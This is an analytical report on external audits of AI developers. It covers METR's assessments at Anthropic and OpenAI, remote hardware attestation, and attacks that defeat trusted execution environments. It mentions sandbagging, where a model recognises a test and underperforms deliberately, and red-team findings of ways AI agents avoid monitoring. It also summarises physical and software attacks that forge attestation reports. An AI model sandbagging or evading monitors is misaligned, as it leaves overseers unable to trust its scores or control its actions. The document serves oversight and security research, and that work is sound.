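METR went into OpenAI after a failure, to answer seven questions. Developers have also begun to let outsiders in before anything goes wrong, to assess how dangerous their models and practices are.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence such an assessment can give. The level rises as auditors rely less on the company's word and look beyond a single system to the whole company. Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 to be the highest level then reached in practice and recommended it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

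For the claim that a developer stores its model weights securely, audits at the four levels might differ like this:

| Level | Reliance on the company | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy; findings mainly concern one system | "The controls on these servers are suitable, if the company described them fully" | A copy of the weights on a system that nobody mentioned |
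| AAL-2 | Less; more access to confidential information and a view of company-wide risks | "We checked every location on the company's list and found the controls working" | A location missing from the list |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take few assumptions for granted | "We searched for copies ourselves and found no others" | A copy that skilled insiders had hidden from the search |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception | "There are no other copies, even if the company wanted to hide one" | Changes after the audit, and risks outside its scope |

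Auditors would need access to staff, training processes, the inside of the models, and records of how the company allocates computing power and makes decisions. The paper suggests that only some of the auditors read the most sensitive material, on the company's premises, or that an AI system summarise it for them. METR had trouble with AI summaries at OpenAI, which shows the weakness of relying on them.

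Because findings go out of date quickly, Brundage and colleagues want periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of settings that change quickly. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse when one stopped being true. The paper calls for research to make the top two levels feasible and affordable, and for the leading companies to try them early.

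### Reviews of what the company wrote

METR's work at Anthropic is the best recent evidence of what assessors can learn from each level of access. Much of that work began with risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is low.

In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on AI automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of Claude Opus 4.6, and METR found that the report had counted one missing answer as a "no". The sample was also small and the questions too coarse. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but largely because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

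The February report also relied on internal tests and on monitoring for signs of faster research. METR had seen some of this material through other projects, but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case about misalignment on eight claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It includes Claude's review of the assessment, and that review would presumably score 0 for independence under Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view in October. The METR reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers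 changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

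A company's veto over reviews can matter even when the company doesn't use it, because outsiders might never learn about a review it blocked. Published critical reviews show that Anthropic tolerates some criticism, but not how much. A reviewer who works only from the company's report can find a bad argument or a miscounted survey, but she has to accept the company's account of what happened inside it.

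### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more to work with for its assessment, published on 5 November 2026, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build their successors, outsiders may have less and less time to assess each generation before the company starts using the next one internally.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

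The team was the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, which is 27.5 person-weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and social harms such as addiction. Covering all four at the six companies in the White House accord would take about 13 person-years if each risk took the same effort at each company. That is probably an underestimate, but even several times as much would be a small expense for these companies. Finding enough people who can do the work is likely to be harder.

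METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks that are easy to specify. The evidence did not all point to the same figure:

| Evidence | Speed relative to the earlier period | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it | Rests partly on redacted evidence |
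| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Most of these fit the data about equally well |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models less tuned to benchmarks |
| Informal staff polls | About 12 times | Staff were judging their own productivity |

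The index is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines the results of many benchmarks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains why the staff polls are so much higher. AI can prepare an experiment in an afternoon, but the experiment may then have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments can all fail. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and not everyone on its team agreed with the main conclusion.

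Access mattered most for Anthropic's unreleased models. METR learned their benchmark scores and when most employees could start using them, so it could place them on the same timeline as the public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, argues that the public models alone could have suggested a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. That explanation does not fit once the unreleased models are included. Including the recent internal models also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

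The interviews helped METR weigh the possible causes of the acceleration. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this.

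Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that the assessors reached their conclusion because they expected it, but it does not show that they read the evidence correctly.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

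According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that the speed-up was 1.97 by one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, so an auditor who checked only whether it was true would probably have passed it. But it was misleading, because a reader could not tell whether Anthropic meant 1.3 or 1.97, or that it thought a figure above two was plausible. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also far smaller than the uncertainty in any of METR's estimates, so the evidence could not firmly establish whether the true figure was above or below two.

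The omission mattered because Anthropic has promised to watch for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the assessment, that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research, which the public wording gave readers little reason to suspect.

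Only someone who could read both versions would have noticed the gap, and METR made it public more than two months after the report appeared. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR read the private version and then publish the comparison.

### What the redactions removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR could share its most general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

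Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on dangerous capabilities, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

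Even people who do not care about Anthropic's profits have some reason to accept its argument. Anyone who worries that AI is developing too quickly, as Anthropic's chief executive said in September that he did, should not want every developer to learn the fastest methods. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which redactions served which purpose.

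Despite the redactions, readers can roughly check METR's estimate of speed. Using only the published benchmark analyses, they would get a range of 1.1 to 2.9, while METR, with all the evidence, would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Readers have much less evidence about whether progress will keep accelerating. Mowshowitz writes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent this, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers must rely on METR's judgement.

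Readers who take METR's word must trust its judgment as well as its honesty. If an assessor reports that a company rented 28 million chip-hours, readers need to believe only that she read the invoices correctly and isn't lying. But much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to put it together. Another competent assessor might have reached a different conclusion from the same material.

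Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had warned of this problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. Evaluators should therefore publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy safety measures that work, and outsiders could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra thought METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came close to this ideal, because a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could. The November assessment fell well short of that ideal.

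Cotra also doubts that checking companies' claims should be the first priority. She argues that most of what companies say about losing control of AI is too general to confirm or refute, so outsiders should spend more of their time producing new evidence. The November assessment supports her argument, because METR would have missed most of what it learned if it had only checked whether Anthropic's sentence about "a factor of 2" was accurate.

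News reports put readers a further step away from the company's data. The one-sentence summary in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) states that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but omits METR's range. Someone who reads only that sentence is relying on a journalist's summary of METR's judgement of Anthropic's data.

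### Who else could read the full report

A UK parliamentary committee asked for the full report, and Anthropic refused on 4 December 2026. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for refusing a committee than for refusing to publish, because a committee can read documents in private. Legislators who may have to decide whether to regulate AI research also have a good reason to want the evidence about its speed. But every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and Anthropic could expect other countries' parliaments to ask for the report too.

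A UK committee also has little power over an American company. Congress has more, and Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that it subpoena Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues suggest a more routine solution, in which the company's board and, in some cases, regulators get the complete report and the public gets a summary or redacted version. A regulator with technical staff could judge better than a committee of legislators whether METR had interpreted the evidence sensibly.

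### The terms of access

METR's general terms, published in October, let it disclose whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed. Readers can then learn that a company removed important evidence, even though they can't see it. METR used this right to disclose in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR could state that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

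Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company gives the usual reasons, misuse and commercial secrecy, for not publishing everything relevant to safety. It therefore wants evaluators to know about as much as its own staff do and to publish their evidence and conclusions. A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), adds that six METR staff are getting desks, company hardware and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team.

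| Work | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any of it; did neither |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews, though Anthropic could decline requests | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the most informative evidence |
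| Access announced in October 2026 | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team | No veto over METR's risk analysis |

In these cases METR published the least evidence when it had the most access, as one would expect, since an assessor who sees only a report written for outside reviewers will come across fewer secrets. The loss of a veto therefore matters less than it seems to if the company can still redact the evidence.

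Anthropic's policy also requires evaluators to be independent, meaning that they should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial condition. According to its *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. It is less clear whether METR meets the operational condition, because its team works with Anthropic's hardware and tools and could not continue without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Having several evaluators would make it more awkward for the company to exclude one that criticised it.

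Access also creates risks for the developer. In 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes that the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, as Mercor was. Having METR work on Anthropic's own machines should reduce this risk.

None of METR's published work appears to reach AAL-2 yet, the near-term goal that Brundage and colleagues set in January. The November assessment had the deep access that AAL-2 requires but covered only one question. The report on four companies was broader, but it was a pilot and dealt only with AI agents that might act against their developer's wishes. The team now inside Anthropic could get closer if it is allowed to choose its own questions.

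### What still rests on the company's word

METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models during its eleven weeks at Anthropic. It analysed their benchmark scores independently, but the scores came from Anthropic's records and are therefore company representations. An error in how Anthropic ran a benchmark would have carried over into METR's estimate. Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate an acceleration that made its own public wording look too cautious, but it could still have made such an error by accident.

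Assessors also rely on a company's answers to questions they cannot investigate. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it gave the company an "assurance checklist". OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). A company will probably answer more carefully if it knows it may have to defend its answers later, but METR could not confirm all of OpenAI's answers.

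Testing a safeguard directly removes some of this dependence. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the work began, though it has since started to. A reviewer who had only read a description of the monitoring system might easily have assumed that it covered those runs.

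Even an assessor with an employee's access can examine only the systems she knows about. She can search Anthropic's files for an undeclared model, but most employees may not have permission to see the most secret projects, so finding nothing would not prove that no such model exists.

A second assessor could reduce the public's dependence on METR by reading the unredacted evidence and making an estimate before seeing METR's. If the two estimates agreed, readers would have more reason to trust METR's judgement. But both assessors would still be using Anthropic's figures, so their agreement would be little evidence that the figures were right. To test the figures, one of the assessors could rerun a few randomly chosen benchmarks on an unreleased model and compare the scores with Anthropic's records.

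## Hardware attestation and audits run in protected hardware

An assessor who reruns a benchmark on a developer's model also needs to know that customers get the same model. The developer could serve a cheaper version or load the wrong file by mistake, and a customer could hardly tell from a few answers. Remote attestation can help by having a processor sign a report of the software it is running. The software usually runs in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected area of the processor designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents.

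### How a chip vouches for its software

Manufacturers differ in the details, but the procedure generally has seven steps:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a secret in the chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key, so that anyone can check the chip's signatures.
2. When the machine starts, code that is very hard to change computes a hash of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it, up to the operating system and beyond.
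3. The machine keeps the hashes where later software cannot rewrite them. In one common design, software can only extend a stored value, replacing it with hash(old value, new program's hash). A malicious program that has already loaded cannot then remove itself from the record.
4. Someone who wants to check the machine sends it a new random number, called a challenge.
5. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes, the version of its own built-in software (its firmware) and the challenge. An old report would contain the wrong challenge, so the machine cannot reuse one.
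6. The checker uses the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip, and that the manufacturer has not revoked that firmware version.
7. The checker compares the hashes with *reference values*, the hashes of the software that ought to be running.

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334* (2023), an architecture published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, give standard names to the parties.

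| Role | What it does | For a developer's AI server |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed report | The server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's key | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | States which hashes to expect | Usually the developer |
| Verifier | Checks the report | The customer's software or a checking service |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The customer |

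This is another attestation chain, in which the customer relies on the verifier, and the verifier relies on the developer for the reference values and on the chip maker for the certificate. The chip maker is the *root of trust*, the party that customers must trust before they can rely on the rest of the chain. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the TEE in AMD's server processors, the TEE's users trust AMD not to have built in a backdoor, to keep its root keys secret, to have written firmware without exploitable flaws and to issue authentic certificates.

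Customers can check almost none of this themselves, but large ones can sometimes examine part of it. Google reviewed the firmware behind TDX, Intel's equivalent, and found five vulnerabilities and 35 other weaknesses or possible improvements, according to Windows Report's *Intel TDX Gets Major Security Upgrade Following Google Collaboration*. Intel has patched all five vulnerabilities. The review made TDX safer but also showed that the root of trust had contained exploitable mistakes while customers were relying on it.

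### Checking which model answered

Suppose an auditor has tested the medical advice of a developer's model, and a hospital wants to know that an answer came from that model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to check:

1. During the audit, a protected machine computes the hash of the model's weights, runs the auditor's test and signs a report that links the hash to the score. It publishes the report in a public log.
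2. The developer later loads the weights into another protected machine, which serves customers. Software on this machine hashes the weights and stops if the result does not match the one in the log.
3. The machine creates an encryption key and includes the public half in its own signed report. The hospital's software checks the report and uses the key to encrypt the question.
4. The machine returns the answer with a signed statement that links it to the question, the weights' hash and the audit score.

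The hospital never sees the weights, and it can keep the statement in case of a dispute. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a statement in court after an accident to prove which model was driving.

The chip may measure only the server software, which then measures the weights. That software could be written to report the audited hash while running different weights. The hospital therefore needs a public copy of the software's code, so that the hospital or someone it trusts can read the code and confirm that the software hashes the weights it actually uses.

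### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report proves only that someone with a key certified by the manufacturer signed these hashes after receiving the challenge. If the chip works as advertised and nobody has stolen its key, the machine must have loaded software with those hashes.

A hash identifies a program but does not make it safe. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that such a credential can prove that a trusted process is running but not what the process will do next. An AI model can answer the same question differently at different times. The developer can also change the model's behaviour by giving it new standing instructions or tools, without changing the weights or their hash. A hospital that cares about those instructions and tools would need the report to cover them too.

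Many attestation reports cover only what the machine loaded when it started. If the server software has a security flaw, an attacker can take it over later, and the report will still show the expected hash. Some systems also log the files the machine opens after startup, but this helps only if someone reads the log.

An attestation report may not come from the machine that receives the customer's data. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert an attested connection to a compromised machine without the user noticing, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The attack is possible because the report identifies the software but not the location of the machine running it.

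A report from one machine also cannot show what other machines are running. A developer could honestly attest a thousand servers and run an unaudited model on another. Attestation can therefore support the claim that an answer came from the audited model, but not the claim that the developer has no unaudited models. Systems that log whole training runs likewise cannot show what happens on machines outside the system.

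Finally, the auditor's test may be poor. If a model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms, the score will be misleading even though the protected machine's signed report of it is genuine.

### The first attested benchmarks

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, the TEE on Amazon's cloud platform, AWS. The developer and the auditor each check that the machine is running the published audit software. The developer then uploads encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads an encrypted test. The developer therefore cannot see the questions and train the model to answer them, and the auditor cannot copy the weights.

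The enclave had limited memory and no graphics processor (GPU), which large models normally run on. The researchers therefore used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compressed it to about four bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, which tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions; a summarisation test; and ToxicChat, which checks for toxic replies.

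| Measure | Compressed model in the enclave | Uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference texts (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Speed, in tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The prototype's enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU, based on the paper's prices. The paper's summary gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that compares an ordinary processor with a GPU. The enclave's speed may be a bigger obstacle. Generating 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours, which is tolerable for multiple-choice questions, but a test of an AI agent can easily produce a million tokens, which would take more than six days. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version using protected GPUs could cut the overhead to about five times.

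Compression also weakens the link between the audit and the model that customers use. The prototype can sign a statement that the small version came from the full one, and the developer can then serve the full version and cite the audit as an approximation. But the two versions' MMLU scores differed by 7.5 percentage points. Their rates of toxic replies were nearly the same, though that may not hold for every safety test. A cautious customer should insist on an audit of the exact version that the developer serves.

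The customer must also trust AWS, which designed the protection and owns the machines. An audit of Claude on Nitro Enclaves would therefore have Amazon, an Anthropic investor, as its root of trust. The developer could repeat the audit on hardware from several makers and let each customer choose which maker to trust. But Schnabl and colleagues warn that this puts the weights at greater risk, because a flaw in any of the TEEs could expose them.

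### Auditing code that nobody may read

In the hospital example, the server software was public. Many developers keep theirs secret, so a customer can't compute the reference values and has to get them from the developer. The customer then learns that a program with a certain hash is running, but only the developer knows what the program does.

Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, a proposal with a confusingly similar title, tries to remove this dependence on the developer. It belongs to an older line of work called *property-based attestation*, which aims to prove that software has some useful property instead of just identifying it. The developer runs two public programs on its private source code, each inside a TEE:

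1. An *attestable builder* turns the source code into a working program. Its signed report links the hash of the source to the hash of the program.
2. An *attestable auditor* runs automated checks on the same source code, such as searching it for known kinds of security flaw. Its report links the hash of the source to the results.
3. When the server is in use, its own signed report gives the hash of the program it is running.

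The customer checks that the running program's hash matches the one in the builder's report, and that the builder and the auditor worked on source code with the same hash. If both match, the running program came from the code that the auditor examined. The customer sees only hashes and the settings and results of the auditor's checks. Because the builder and auditor are public, anyone can compute their reference values without asking the developer.

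Imamura's method also works for private weights. These weights need no builder, so the attestable auditor can test them directly, for example on how well the model resists instructions hidden in its input. Schnabl and colleagues did something close to this. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes attesting properties of large generative models in a similar way, using Intel's TDX with an Nvidia GPU.

Imamura has so far demonstrated only part of the method. An Intel TEE ran a syntax check and a simple security scanner on a Python script and signed the results. He did not try the method on a large AI system. It also works only for checks that a program can carry out. An attested auditor could search code for a hidden password, but it could not interview employees, as METR did at Anthropic, or ask for documents that the developer had left out.

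A developer could also run many audits and publish only the best result. Suppose a model passes a test one time in five because its answers vary. In ten independent attempts, it would have about an 89% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89), and the signed report of that pass would be genuine. Imamura recommends that customers specify which checks they require, including their settings. Customers should also ask how many times the developer ran the checks, or require it to record every attempt in a public log before the result is known.

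If researchers find a flaw in the TEE, the manufacturer can revoke the affected firmware version, which invalidates every audit report issued under it. The developer then has to update the machine and rerun the audits. This is easy for a scanner that takes minutes, but much harder for a long test of a large model.

### Protection for AI chips

Early TEEs protected only the central processor, so they were of little use for large AI models. Nvidia added GPU protection with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). Imamura lists the later Blackwell and Rubin generations as also supporting it. In an AI server, the software in the central processor's TEE must get a separate signed report from each GPU before sending that GPU any weights or data. A customer therefore often has to trust two chip makers.

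In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues noted that Nvidia's protection did not yet work across several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models. Nvidia has since advertised Rubin as protecting a whole rack of chips together. Developers can turn on the protection without changing their applications, but it is much harder for outsiders to judge. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an IBM study, describes the system behind it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

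The best-known uses in production are meant to protect users' privacy. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for a phone, and Apple publishes the server software so that researchers can inspect it. Meta's Private Processing does a similar job for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google announced its own version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. In each case, the user's device checks that the server is running approved software before sending any data.

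These systems' guarantees cover what happens to the data, not whether the model passed a safety test. The companies also write the software on the phone that does the checking, so most users rely on outside researchers to confirm that the check is real. According to SC Media, Sardar's diversion attack affected Meta's system, which shows that outside scrutiny is worthwhile.

In 2024 OpenAI called for AI chips that could keep a model's weights encrypted until the weights reached an attested machine. In 2025 Anthropic published a study, written with the start-up Pattern Labs (now Irregular), of how to run models this way. Both documents set out goals and designs, but neither describes a service that lets customers check which weights produced an answer.

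In the arrangement OpenAI described, the developer would be the relying party, because it would release the key to its weights only after checking the machine. This could make the claim "the weights are stored securely" more credible, since a thief who copied the encrypted file could not read it without the key. Developers have a much stronger commercial reason to build this system than one that lets customers check up on them, although much of the hardware would be the same.

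### Attacks on the protections

Since October 2025, several research teams have defeated these protections. The attacks in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) required physical access to the machine. Three attacks on AMD processors required only control of the host's software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) and *Mior* (2026) describe two of them, and the Tom's Hardware article *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes the third, Fabricked.

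| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical access and control of the machine's software | Under $1,000 | Attackers can forge Intel reports, and unprotected work can pass Nvidia's check |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Control of the host's software | None | Host can read and change protected memory and forge AMD reports |
| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) | Control of the host's software | None | Attackers can extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's first SEV-SNP chips |
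| *Mior* (September 2026) | Control of the host's software | None | Host can read and change protected memory and forge AMD reports |
| DDRop (September 2026) | One brief visit, then control of the machine's software | $159 | A tampered system can pass Intel's attestation as a trusted one |

Physical attacks used to look expensive. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of $170,000 for the equipment, but they built theirs from second-hand parts. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that earlier devices for tampering with memory, not just reading it, worked only on an older type of memory than today's cloud servers use.

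TEE.fail has the widest consequences, because a key stolen from one genuine Intel machine can sign false reports about any other. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to vouch for a data-centre machine he had never touched. TEE.fail also showed that an Nvidia report from a different computer could be passed off as coming from the attacker's own machine. This is a common-cause failure, because the false Intel report also removed the assurance that the Nvidia report came from the same machine.

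AMD designed SEV-SNP to resist a hostile host, so the three software attacks defeat protection it was meant to provide. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with new firmware and revoke the old version. Intel, however, considers physical attacks out of scope. Its *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change this position, which Intel had also taken on two earlier physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot repair the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

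The manufacturers do not always apply this rule. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack that AMD considered out of scope but mitigated anyway in December 2025. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, AMD also announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal AI Edge chips in November 2026. Those chips are a separate product line from the server processors in these attacks.

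### When the owner of the machine is under scrutiny

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer. A large cloud provider locks its data centres, watches its technicians, and would lose far more from a scandal than it could gain from one customer's secrets. But *AMD SEV-SNP* notes that the same company usually owns the building and runs the host software, so customers oddly trust it as the owner while distrusting it as the operator.

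This becomes a serious problem when an AI developer owns the machines and attests to its own conduct, because its technicians have unlimited physical access to them. Suppose the developer in the hospital example wanted to replace the audited model with a cheaper one. DDRop would let a tampered server produce a report with the hash of the unmodified server software. The server could then report the hash of the audited weights while running the cheaper model, and it would pass every check by the hospital. The parts would cost $159, which is trivial for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run.

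However, the financial cost understates the difficulty, because someone at the company would have to order the deception, and several people would have to carry it out and keep quiet. Most developers would probably never try. Attestation is also very good at catching honest mistakes, such as serving the wrong version of a model or mixing up two sets of test results.

Suppose a customer thinks there is a 90% chance that a developer is serving the audited model, an 8% chance that it is serving another by mistake and a 2% chance that it is doing so deliberately. If attestation catches every mistake but no deliberate substitution, a valid report raises the probability that the developer is serving the audited model from 90% to about 98% (0.90 ÷ 0.92). All the remaining doubt is about deception, and further reports from the same machines will not reduce it.

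Chuang and colleagues report that some users of TEEs now accept only processors known to be in secure places. These users would reject an attestation signed with a key that someone extracted from a processor at home. But someone has to attest to each processor's location, and that attestation must also be trusted. If the developer owns the data centre, its statement about where the processors are is weak evidence.

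Ansari rated 20 ways of overseeing deployed AI models, including ways of verifying which model is running, and found that 15 already have a basis in commercial technology. But they are only this ready if the operator cooperates, and none of the 20 was adequate against an operator with the resources of a state.

For audits, Imamura recommends that a neutral third party host the TEE. A developer hosting it could forge a good result. The auditor isn't ideal either, because physical access might let her steal the weights. A cloud provider could host it if it had no stake in the outcome, which would exclude Amazon for Anthropic's models. One audit needs only a few machines, so moving it to a neutral site is practical.

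Serving all of a developer's customers from neutral machines would be far harder. But the neutral host could keep an encrypted copy of the audited model, and an auditor posing as an ordinary customer could put the same questions to that copy and to the public service. The answers would not match word for word, because model outputs are usually partly random. Over thousands of questions, the auditor could probably still detect a cheaper substitute from the pattern of answers, even if its server had a perfect signed report.

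## Hardware that records or limits AI workloads

An auditor can probably tell whether customers are getting the audited model by comparing the public service with a stored copy of that model. But she learns nothing from this comparison about machines that never serve customers. A developer could train an undeclared model on those machines, and every attested server would still report correctly.

### Declared and undeclared work

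Baker and colleagues distinguish two things an inspector has to establish. The first is that the declared work was as described, meaning that the models came from the data and code the developer named and that the test results are real. The second is that no undeclared work took place in known data centres, in hidden ones or on large scattered collections of chips.

Even a perfect record of one run does not rule out other, unrecorded runs, so most proposals for monitoring hardware include both a way to check records and a way to detect missing ones.

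### What a workload certificate records

A *workload certificate* is a signed record of what a chip did during part of a run. Designs vary, but the procedure could go like this:

1. Before training, the developer publishes *commitments* to its program, its starting weights and the order of its training data. A commitment is a short cryptographic value that fixes data without revealing it, so that later changes can be detected.
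2. The software divides the run into segments of, say, 100 training steps. At the end of each segment, the chip or its host computes a commitment to the current weights, and notes the time, the data used and the number of operations.
3. Each record includes a hash of the previous one. Nobody can then remove or alter a record without changing all the later ones.
4. The chip signs the record with its attestation key and sends it to a log that the developer does not control.
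5. When the run is over, a verifier picks segments at random. The developer supplies the weights and data for those segments, and a separate computer runs them again to see whether they produce the weights in the record.

The verifier must choose the segments after the records are in the log, or the developer could prepare honest records for those segments alone. Both sides must also trust the separate computer, since it will hold the developer's weights. Baker and colleagues suggest using small clusters that both sides can physically guard. The verifier would learn only whether each segment matched.

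Re-running a recorded workload on another machine makes the evidence much less dependent on the chip. Someone who has stolen the chip's key can sign any record, but would struggle to forge one that produces the right weights when re-run.

### How much a sample can find

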